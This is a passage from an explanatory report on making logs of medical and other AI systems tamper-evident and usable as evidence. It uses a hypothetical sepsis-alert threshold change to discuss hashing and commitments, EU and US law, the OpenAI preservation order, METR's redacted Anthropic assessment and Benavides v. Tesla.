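In 2014, New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips and mistakenly relied on unsalted hashes to hide the cab and driver numbers. Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, hashed every possible number and identified the cabs and drivers within hours.

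The software needs a fresh salt each time it hashes a patient's number. If it reused the same salt, the same hash would appear in all of that patient's entries, and a reader could link them without knowing the patient's name.

### Whether a hash is still personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. Under the guidelines, encrypted personal data and salted hashes of personal data both count as personal data. Once the hospital destroys the salt, nobody should be able to link the hash to the original data, as long as the hash algorithm remains secure and the salt never leaked. According to the guidelines, an unsalted hash generally gives too little protection on a public blockchain.

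The Board rejects the excuse that deletion is technically impossible. It accepts that an emptied entry can stay in the chain so that others can still check the remaining entries, as in the design above. For some corrections, it allows a later entry that cancels the earlier one. Its advice on hashes is less consistent. In one passage it recommends keyed hashes as proof that data exist, but in another it advises against putting hashed personal data on a blockchain because erasure requests are then hard to grant.

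The guidelines are most favourable to commitments that are "perfectly hiding", meaning that even unlimited computing power could not recover the data. Salted hashes don't guarantee this, but a Pedersen commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen, does:

```
C = g^m × h^r
```

Here m is the value, r is a random number, and g and h are fixed public numbers in a form of arithmetic that wraps around. For any other value of m, some r gives the same C, so C alone contains no information about m. But a false opening therefore always exists. The hospital could present a score of 0.31 as 0.29 if it found the matching r, which is infeasible today but would be possible with a large quantum computer. No commitment can protect both privacy and evidence against unlimited computing power. For medical records that may serve as evidence for decades, a hash with a long salt seems the better choice.

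Most of this guidance concerns ledgers shared by several organisations. Chains that one organisation runs for itself are partly outside its scope, though the GDPR still applies to them. The law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes from the April 2025 draft. Some respondents had objected to the EDPB's preference for permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) kept that preference because such chains make it easier to allocate responsibility.

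A witness that holds only roots is less likely than the hospital to be holding personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in *EDPS v SRB*, that data with the names replaced are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. A witness cannot identify anyone from a root that covers thousands of salted commitments.

### What timing and entry counts reveal

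The timing of commitments may reveal information even if nobody can open them. A ward of 20 patients, each scored every 15 minutes, adds 80 entries an hour to its log. If the rate falls to 76 after 06:00, one patient has left the ward, and a visitor who knows who was there may guess which one. A log's name can also be revealing if the log belongs to a psychiatric unit or an HIV clinic.

The hospital can hide most of this by publishing one root an hour and adding dummy entries until every batch is the same size. The dummies would confuse an auditor who compares the number of scores with the admissions records, so the hospital should open the dummy commitments to show the auditor that they are empty.

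The audit trail can also identify staff. According to the EDPB, a public key that can identify a person is personal data, and retention limits apply to whatever that person signed with it. The doctor's signature therefore belongs inside the encrypted record, and the hospital's server can sign the root.

### When a court forbids deletion

Destroying a key can't be undone, which is a problem if a court later wants the record. The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

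In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had asked for deletion. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users or privacy laws required deletion. She wanted to find out whether the deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

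OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) calls the demand an overreach that conflicts with the company's promises to users. The order to keep deleted chats covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It exempted Enterprise and Edu, as well as business customers whose contracts say that OpenAI stores nothing. If a doctor had asked a personal ChatGPT account about a patient in the summer of 2025 and then deleted the chat, OpenAI would have kept it.

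The court refused within days to reconsider, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. In October it approved a compromise. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended, as of 26 September, the general duty to keep newly deleted chats. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving output from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can open the stored chats.

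The parties also fought over how many of the undeleted chats the publishers could examine. OpenAI offered 20 million and the Times wanted 120 million, The Decoder reported. OpenAI estimated that preparing the smaller set would take about 12 weeks and the larger about 36. In January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

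The original dispute was partly about how many conversations OpenAI had deleted. OpenAI told the court that it had deleted a "fraction" of them, and the publishers argued that the number was significant. If OpenAI had logged a salted commitment for every chat, both sides could have counted the deletions without reading any chats. Separate keys would also let a hospital obey a narrower order by keeping the keys for patients involved in a lawsuit and continuing to destroy expired keys for everyone else. That works only if the parties can name the records they need, which the publishers couldn't do because they hadn't seen the chats.

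### Showing an investigator part of a log

An inclusion proof lets an investigator check one entry without seeing the rest. But to judge the sepsis case, the investigator needs all of the patient's entries and some assurance that none is missing. The software can number each patient's entries separately, inside the encrypted part, and write a closing entry with the total when the patient leaves. If the total is 212, the hospital hands over 212 records with their salts and inclusion proofs, and the investigator checks that the numbers run from 1 to 212.

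The software can also make a separate commitment for each field in an entry and then hash the commitments together. The hospital can then open the score, the threshold and the screen layout without revealing the blood results. The EU's digital identity wallet uses the same technique so that people can prove their age without showing their address.

A regulator may need only a total, such as the number of scores between 0.30 and 0.40 on one ward in a day. For this, the software makes a Pedersen commitment to 1 for each score in that range and to 0 for every other score. The regulator multiplies all the commitments together:

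```
C_1 × C_2 × ... × C_n = g^(m_1 + ... + m_n) × h^(r_1 + ... + r_n)
```

The hospital reveals the two sums, and the regulator checks that they produce the same result. If the first sum is 57, the regulator learns that 57 of the day's 1,920 scores were in the range, but not whose they were. The hospital must also give a zero-knowledge proof that each hidden value is 0 or 1, because one hidden value of −20 would turn 57 into 37.

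Totals can still reveal information about individual patients. If the total is 57 for all 20 patients and 51 for 19 of them, the remaining patient had six such scores. The hospital should set a minimum group size and refuse requests for groups that differ by only a few patients.

### Who may read the log

An intact log holds nobody to account if no outsider may read it. Fujitsu's audit data were of little use to the subpostmasters who couldn't get them. The possible readers of the two sepsis logs have different strengths:

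| Reader | What they could read | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or family | The patient's own entries, including who opened the file | Strongest reason to look | May be ill or bereaved, and usually needs an expert |
| Regulator | Both logs, at every hospital using the model | Can compare hospitals and demand answers | Limited staff, and may have approved the product |
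| Court | Entries that bear on the dispute | Can compel both vendor and hospital | Acts only if somebody sues, often years later |
| Independent auditor | Random samples from both logs | Can find a fault before it harms anyone | The organisation under audit often chooses and pays the auditor |
| Public | The vendor's release log and hospital totals | Many readers with different interests | Cannot check individual cases |

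Patients need access to the records to protect their privacy as well as to investigate harm. In *I v. Finland*, a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at the hospital where she both worked and received treatment had read her file. The hospital's system kept only the five most recent viewings of a file, and it showed the viewer's department but not their name. She couldn't prove her case and lost in the Finnish courts. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated her right to private life.

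The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about a Finnish bank, that the GDPR's right of access lets people learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data. They generally can't demand the employees' names unless they need them to exercise their rights. A hospital can choose to disclose more, and Estonia's national health portal already shows patients who has opened their records.

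No single group of readers is enough. Patients could read their own entries, and an auditor with no financial tie to the vendor could sample both logs each year. Regulators and courts could then start from what the patients and auditor found when they demand the rest of the records.

### The trade-secret objection

A vendor may refuse to open its release log because competitors could learn how it built the model. The objection is serious for the weights and training data, which may have cost millions to produce. It is much weaker for the threshold of 0.40, since a hospital can't use the product safely without knowing when it will stay silent. Test results fall in between because they might show rivals which approaches failed, but they are also the evidence that the change was safe.

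Courts disagree about how much a private company may withhold. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing even though its maker kept the method secret, provided the judges also received written warnings about its limits. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors and the maker of a DNA-analysis program to show its source code to the defence under a confidentiality order. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues that such orders protect trade secrets well enough in criminal cases, so companies need no special right to withhold evidence. A confidentiality order would also suit a lawsuit over the sepsis patient, but it would prevent the experts from sharing what they read with other hospitals.

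The vendor can disclose some facts publicly without revealing the model. It can publish a cryptographic commitment to each test report and show the report itself to a regulator, or use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the approved model produced a score. The hospital has the most influence before it buys. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness*, a set of debating exercises on AI evidence, includes the proposition that buyers choose a vendor's secrecy when they sign the contract. That overstates how much choice a small hospital has when it has only one possible supplier, but a health service that buys for many hospitals could insist on access.

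The design of the log can also keep information secret, because a court cannot obtain a prompt that nobody kept. A model essay in the same collection points out that engineers decide whether to store a prompt or only its hash long before any dispute.

### What METR could read and what it could publish

A recent assessment of the AI company Anthropic shows how much a record-holder can control even after giving an outsider access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR figures on training, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3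 to 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help competitors develop AI faster. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

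Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a broader reason for this arrangement. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This reasonably addresses the trade-secret problem if readers can rely on the evaluator's judgement. In this case, METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers could not choose between them.

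Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had anticipated the difficulty six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should be able to form their own view of the evidence. Otherwise, they can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

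An earlier Anthropic report shows what readers of a public version can miss. The public version of its August 2026 risk report said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

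A hospital's contract with its sepsis vendor could copy the better parts of this arrangement. The auditor should be free to publish its conclusions and to say where the vendor removed evidence and whether the conclusions depend on that evidence. The contract should also limit redactions to listed subjects and have a regulator settle disagreements, so that the vendor can't hide an embarrassing test result by calling it a trade secret.

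Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report and Anthropic's other information. If Anthropic had published a salted commitment to each redacted passage when the report came out, Congress could check that it was reading the same text METR had read.

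## Legal duties to keep logs and produce them as evidence

Congress or a patient's lawyer can use a published commitment to check a document only after its holder has handed it over. Regulation, civil court rules and the sepsis vendor's contract with the hospital determine whether the vendor must keep a log and whether it must show it to anyone. The EU's AI Act contains the most specific duty to log what an AI system does, but that duty does not apply yet.

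### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise it in use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the current text.

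The Act lists compulsory log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act lists no fields for a sepsis model, but it is better read as requiring the log to include a new threshold, such as the change to 0.40, because that may amount to a substantial modification. A vendor could claim that times and scores are enough, but a log with only those would not show the change.

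Article 19 requires the provider, here the vendor, to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, here the hospital. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Regulators can demand the vendor's logs, but these articles give patients no right to see them.

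Six months is short for a medical dispute. A family that first consults a lawyer in the seventh month might find that the hospital had lawfully deleted the entry for 02:14, unless national rules on medical records required it to be kept longer. The vendor has to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market, including a description of changes to the system and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The vendor would therefore have to keep the report that justified 0.40 far longer than the hospital had to keep the log of what happened under it. However, the report would need only an ordinary signature, which is easy to backdate.

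### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| System | Medical example | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| A use listed in Annex III of the Act | Triage of emergency patients | 2 December 2027 |
| A regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment | Most AI medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
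| Either kind, already on the market by its date | An older sepsis model | Only after a significant change to its design |
| An older system intended for public authorities | Possibly one made for public hospitals | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, as it must for most AI devices. The sepsis model's date would therefore be 2 August 2028. A triage tool that is also a medical device seems to fall into both groups, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

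Even the 2028 date is provisional. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where medical device law already gives equal protection, and it may then limit some of the AI Act's requirements for those products. It can limit Articles 12 and 19, among other provisions, but not the hospital's duty in Article 26.

A separate revision of the device rules could go further. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a Commission proposal to move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements don't apply directly. The Commission would have to adopt a further act to restore any of them. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal. The full Parliament planned to vote in December, according to Redacción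 Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

### After a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes.

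If the sepsis vendor put the threshold back to 0.30 on the ward's server to see what would happen, it could destroy the best evidence of the server's settings that night. Article 73 only requires the vendor to tell the authorities before doing this, not to get their permission. The rule refers to investigations, so it doesn't clearly stop a routine update from overwriting the same settings.

For medical devices, the AI Act limits this reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, covers the reporting of deaths and injuries. It sets the same deadlines of 15 and ten days and has a nearly identical ban on altering the device before informing the authorities. Its definition of an incident includes inadequate information from the manufacturer, which could cover a failure to tell the hospital about 0.40. In 2026, the Regulation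 would protect the evidence better than the AI Act.

### Whether Article 12 requires tamper-evidence

Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or storage outside the operator's control. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use or output. That may oblige a vendor to protect its log from intruders, but a vendor editing its own log is not an unauthorised third party.

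The Futurium post *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that the Act nevertheless needs more than an ordinary log to achieve its purpose. The Commission runs Futurium as a discussion site, but the post gives the opinion of the developer of Vaara, a tool for signing AI agents' records. The developer reasons that people ask for these logs when they no longer trust the operator, and that extra detail doesn't help if they can only take the operator's word for it. The post therefore recommends a signed receipt for every action. The receipts would be numbered so that gaps show, and outsiders could check them with software that shares no code with the operator's.

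The recommended design does not meet the developer's own standard, because an operator with the signing key could still rewrite the receipts and sign them again. If Article 12 requires logs that a stranger who distrusts the operator can check, it must also require something like a witness, which is a very broad interpretation of the word "logs".

The legislators could have written such a requirement. They listed exact fields for biometric systems in the same article, and in another regulation adopted in 2024, on electronic identification, they defined an electronic ledger as one that ensures the integrity and chronological order of its records. A company that breaches the AI Act's logging duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and courts hesitate to punish companies for breaking a rule the text doesn't state. The purposes listed in Article 12 also mostly concern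 monitoring, which an honest operator can do with an ordinary log.

The narrower view is the more convincing reading of the law. The vendor's argument works better as advice to buyers and to the committees that write technical standards, who can still ask for more than the Act requires.

### The logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970 is a draft international standard for AI logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* gives its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. The scope doesn't mention tamper-evidence. ComplexDiscovery reports that the standard went to its final ballot on 28 August 2026. At that stage, national standards bodies vote for or against the text and can no longer make technical changes. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the publication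 date for the European edition.

An international standard alone doesn't show that a product complies with the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that a European standard has to link the technical work to the Act's articles. Once the Commission has cited that European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply. For logging, the European standard is prEN 18229-1, a draft that went out for comment in May 2026. iTeh Standards (*prEN 18229-1*) lists publication for 30 May 2027, only six months before the first logging duties begin. If the final text requires only ordinary logs, a vendor that keeps them will be hard to fault under Article 12.

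### Product liability and withheld evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives companies a stronger reason to keep good records, because a company that withholds them can lose its case. The Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects introduced by updates under their control. A patient harmed by a change like the one to 0.40 would not face the obstacles that Lawton and colleagues describe in English law.

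Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, a patient generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private vendor, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The sepsis patient's collapse in 2026 came too early for the new rules. If the same thing happened in 2029 with a product first sold that year, a claim by the family could go as follows:

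1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the score of 0.31 and the missing alert.
2. The court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets, and the court can ask for the evidence in a form that people can easily understand.
3. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
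4. The vendor can try to rebut that presumption with other evidence.

The family would still have to prove the harm and, in principle, that the defect caused it. The court presumes the causal link if the harm is of a kind that typically follows from the defect. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove despite disclosure, the court also presumes it if the family shows that it is likely.

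A vendor that never recorded its tests has nothing to disclose, so step 3 might not apply. The directive partly closes this gap by separately presuming a defect in products that break mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. Its preamble says this includes products without the means to log their operation as the law requires. From August 2028, a medical AI system that doesn't meet Article 12 could therefore put its maker at a disadvantage in court as well as with regulators.

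The directive normally gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, with an outer limit of ten years from the product's release, or 25 for some injuries that are slow to appear. A vendor that deletes its logs after six months may be destroying evidence it will need to rebut a presumption. The directive doesn't cover claims that a hospital or doctor was negligent. The Commission proposed similar disclosure rules for claims based on fault but withdrew them in 2025, so what the hospital must produce depends on national law.

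### Getting a log admitted in a US court

American judges don't require logs to be tamper-evident, and neither does HIPAA's duty to record activity, so most hospital logs reach court without hashes. The federal rules described here apply in federal courts, but many malpractice cases are in state courts, whose rules are often similar.

Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside court and that a party offers as proof that it is true. Judges usually exclude hearsay, but the rule covers only statements made by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker that Google Earth had placed automatically was not hearsay. The score of 0.31 is also a machine's output, whereas a developer's note that the new threshold was "tested on past patients" is a person's statement.

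If the family offers that note against the vendor, it can be admitted as the opposing party's own statement. If the vendor offers it in its own defence, the vendor must normally rely on the business records exception in Rule 803(6). The record must date from about the time of the event, come from someone with knowledge, and be part of the company's regular practice. The other side can still have it excluded by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court rejected a railway's record of its driver's account of a collision because the railway collected such accounts mainly for lawsuits. A release note written before the collapse is therefore much more likely to be admitted under this exception than an explanation written afterwards.

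A party offering a machine's output as evidence must also authenticate it by giving the court enough reason to find that the output is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person, who may work for the log-keeper, can certify this in writing instead of testifying. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first court order that directly tested the authentication of an AI agent's log.

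One of the model essays in its collection argues that an agent's log is the first draft of its operator's defence. It adds that keeping records of only one request in 100 can make sense as engineering but ruin the log's value as evidence. In the interrogation that follows, the tutor rejects the claim about motive but accepts that the log is designed, so lawyers should ask how its makers designed it. For the sepsis log, they should request the logging settings and deletion schedule along with the entries.

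Under proposed Rule 707, when a party offers AI output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the reliability test for experts if an expert would have had to justify the same conclusion. The test requires sufficient data and reliable methods, properly applied. The federal judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025. A year later it was still unsettled, and the committee responsible was due to return to it in the autumn of 2026. The rule would matter if the vendor offered 0.31 to prove that the patient probably didn't have sepsis, but it should matter much less if the doctor offered it only to show what was on the screen.

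### When a party has lost the data

In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. A party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data once it expects a lawsuit, which for the hospital might be the morning of the collapse. If it loses data because it failed to take those steps, and the data cannot be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling jurors to assume that the data were unfavourable or deciding the case against the party outright.

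Under Rule 37(e), a hospital that loses log entries through carelessness risks less than one that deletes them on purpose, and the injured party may struggle to tell which happened. The EU directive's presumption is stricter because it doesn't require proof of intent. Rule 37(e) also covers only data that once existed, so if the vendor changed the threshold through a settings page that wrote no log entry, it has lost nothing under the rule.

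Tamper-evidence helps answer the first question in such a dispute, whether an entry ever existed. A signed receipt or a gap in the numbering can prove that it did. A log of deletions can show who removed it and when, but the judge must still decide why.

### What a valid hash proves in court

Courts already accept hashes for the narrow purpose of showing that a copy of electronic data matches the original. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person can certify the match, and the committee that wrote the rule expected people to do this by comparing hashes. In the EU, a timestamp from an approved provider carries a legal presumption that its date is accurate and the data are unchanged. The other side can rebut that presumption only with evidence.

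If the hospital produces the 02:14 entry, an inclusion proof and a root that a witness signed at 07:00, the court can conclude that the entry existed by 07:00 and hasn't changed since. The hospital's signature shows that somebody with access to its key signed the data. The court still needs other evidence to decide who used the key, whether the software recorded the correct score, what the doctor understood, and whether the log left out anything that no number or receipt would reveal. An opponent may also question whether the signature's algorithm is still secure, which is reasonable after the announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI.

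Vermont's statute on blockchain records also creates a presumption that a properly certified record is authentic, but explicitly does not extend it to the truth of the contents. A judge who assumes that an intact log is correct would repeat the mistake English courts made when they presumed that the Horizon computers worked.

There are still no standards for what makes an AI record useful as evidence. Scanlon (2026), in *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, calls on forensic specialists to define them and on regulators to ensure that investigators can examine these systems. Until such standards exist, each side's expert will have to explain the log to the judge from first principles.

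### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Within about three minutes, the car had sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data from the crash. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car then deleted its own copy. That left Tesla with the only readily accessible record of what Autopilot had detected. When the police and later the families' lawyers looked for the data, Tesla did not produce it, and for years it told the lawyers it could not find the package.

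The car's Autopilot computer had survived. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the families hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who examined a copy of the computer's memory and found traces of the deleted package and evidence that the upload had succeeded. Tesla then found the data on its own servers. Its lawyers told the court that the company had been clumsy and had not meant to hide anything.

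On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee responsible for the rest. It assessed the families' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Jurors heard about the missing data, but their verdict concerned Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings, so nobody can say how much its absence affected the award. The case shows that ordinary litigation can obtain a record from an unwilling company, but doing so required a surviving computer, a specialist with rare skills and lawyers who could afford to keep looking. A family suing over one night's care in a hospital may have none of these.

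The case also qualifies Bryson and Theodorou's praise for the logs of driverless cars. Autopilot is only driver assistance, but Tesla's car also recorded the crash in detail. The families lacked access to that record. If the car had given its owner a signed receipt with the package's hash before deleting the local copy, the families could have proved from the start that Tesla had received the package.

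### Writing the duties into a contract

A hospital doesn't have to wait until 2028 to demand logs, because it can make them a condition of purchase. It also needs to define what counts as a failure, which is harder. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes three promises that a health system could test:

| Promise | Evidence | Example of a breach |
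|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the model's probabilities match what happens to patients | Sensitivity, calibration error | Results are materially worse than at deployment |
| Scope and equity: the model works for each group it is meant for | The same measures for each group | Performance falls among older patients |
| Shift and uncertainty: the model signals when a case is unfamiliar | How uncertain its predictions are, and how often it declines to give one | It stays confident when the patients change |

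The vendor supplies the evidence, and the health system's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it every year and after each model update. A breach leads to an investigation, retraining or possibly suspension. Kelly acknowledges that many of these measures have no accepted pass mark, and suggests comparing them with the model's results from when the hospital first deployed it.

The choice of measure matters in the sepsis case. Expected calibration error sorts patients into groups by score, and compares each group's average score with the share who turned out to be ill:

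```
ECE = sum over groups of (n_g / N) × |average score - share ill|
```

Here n_g is the number of patients in a group and N is the total. Suppose 900 patients average a score of 0.05 and 6% of them have sepsis, while another 100 average 0.40 and 30% of them have it. The error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.019. The formula doesn't include the alert threshold, so changing the threshold to 0.40 wouldn't affect the error. Measuring sensitivity would reveal the change, since it fell from 84% to 71% in the earlier example. But Kelly's checks follow a "model update", and the vendor could say it hadn't updated the model. The contract should therefore treat every change to a threshold, prompt or filter as an update.

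Kelly uses "contractual" to mean an agreement about governance, and the framework does not define legal liability. To make the promises enforceable, the hospital's lawyers would have to add remedies such as a refund, a right to terminate or compensation. They could also require the vendor to send its roots to a witness, keep its logs for as long as a patient can sue, and give the hospital a copy. The contract could provide that, between the vendor and the hospital, any release missing from the witnessed log counts as unapproved, so the hospital would not have to prove that the vendor acted carelessly.

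If the vendor builds on another company's model, it needs similar terms from that company. The AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and most of its suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for some of these contracts.

These contracts bind only the companies and hospitals that sign them, so patients usually can't enforce the logging clause. The hospital may prefer a quiet settlement with its vendor to a public dispute. A health service can add a clause that lets patients, or a regulator acting for them, demand the relevant log entries.

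## Using the records to find who was responsible

Suppose an independent investigator takes up the sepsis case three months after the collapse. The hospital and the vendor kept witnessed logs, and their contract gives the investigator access to both. The investigator has to combine three streams of entries: the model's scores and the clinicians' screen views from the hospital's log, and the developers' changes from the vendor's release log.

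### Putting the entries in order

The investigator starts by checking the proofs, countersignatures and entry counts described earlier. A failed check limits which entries the investigator can rely on, but the investigation can continue. If the hospital's log has a gap around 02:20 and the vendor's log is intact, there is still strong evidence of the threshold change, but not of what the doctor saw on the screen.

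Clock errors can make the order of events look wrong even when every proof works. A server timestamped the score, and a ward workstation timestamped the screen view. If the workstation's clock was seven minutes fast, the doctor actually looked at 02:13, before the software had computed 0.31, and saw the previous score. A hash chain fixes the order in which entries joined the log, but this may differ from the order of events if a workstation queues its entries. Including the displayed score's number in the screen-view entry is safer because the two clocks then don't have to agree.

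Suppose the combined timeline looks like this:

| Time | Stream | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 15:10 | Developer | An engineer raises the threshold to 0.40 and a product manager approves. The test report shows sensitivity falling from 84% to 71% |
| Day 1, 16:05 | Developer | The vendor sends a notice to the hospital's IT department, whose server returns a signed acknowledgement |
| Day 10, 01:59 | Model | Score 0.28, no alert |
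| Day 10, 02:14 | Model | Score 0.31, threshold 0.40, no alert |
| Day 10, 02:20 | Clinician | The doctor's account has the 02:14 score on screen for four seconds, in plain text |
| Day 10, 02:29 to 05:59 | Model | Fifteen more scores, rising from 0.32 to 0.38, no alert |
| Day 10, 06:00 | Clinician | A nurse records the collapse |

Rerunning the alert rule confirms that a score of 0.31 would have triggered an alert at the old threshold but not at the new one. The earlier score of 0.28 shows that 02:14 was the first time the old threshold would have made a difference. In this version the patient's score never reached 0.40, so the change removed the alert altogether. If the score had reached 0.40 at 04:29, the change would only have delayed the alert by two and a quarter hours. The investigator should also check that the ward's other alerts were delivered that night, since a broken paging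 system would have blocked this one at any threshold.

The release log lists the two people who made and approved the change. The hash of the test report dates from before the release, so the vendor had the figures on missed patients when it released the change. The acknowledgement proves that the notice reached the hospital's server, but not that anyone read it. The hospital's log has no entry for forwarding the notice to the ward. Someone may still have mentioned the new threshold at a shift handover, so the investigator has to interview the staff.

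### Whether an earlier alert would have helped

The investigator still has to work out whether staff would have acted on an alert at 02:14 and whether treatment would have worked.

Before the change, the software sent alerts for scores between 0.30 and 0.40, and the investigator can check the hospital's log to see how staff responded. If night staff gave antibiotics within an hour to 45 of the last 60 septic patients with such alerts, the doctor would probably have treated this patient after an alert. If they treated only six that quickly, the missing alert made much less difference.

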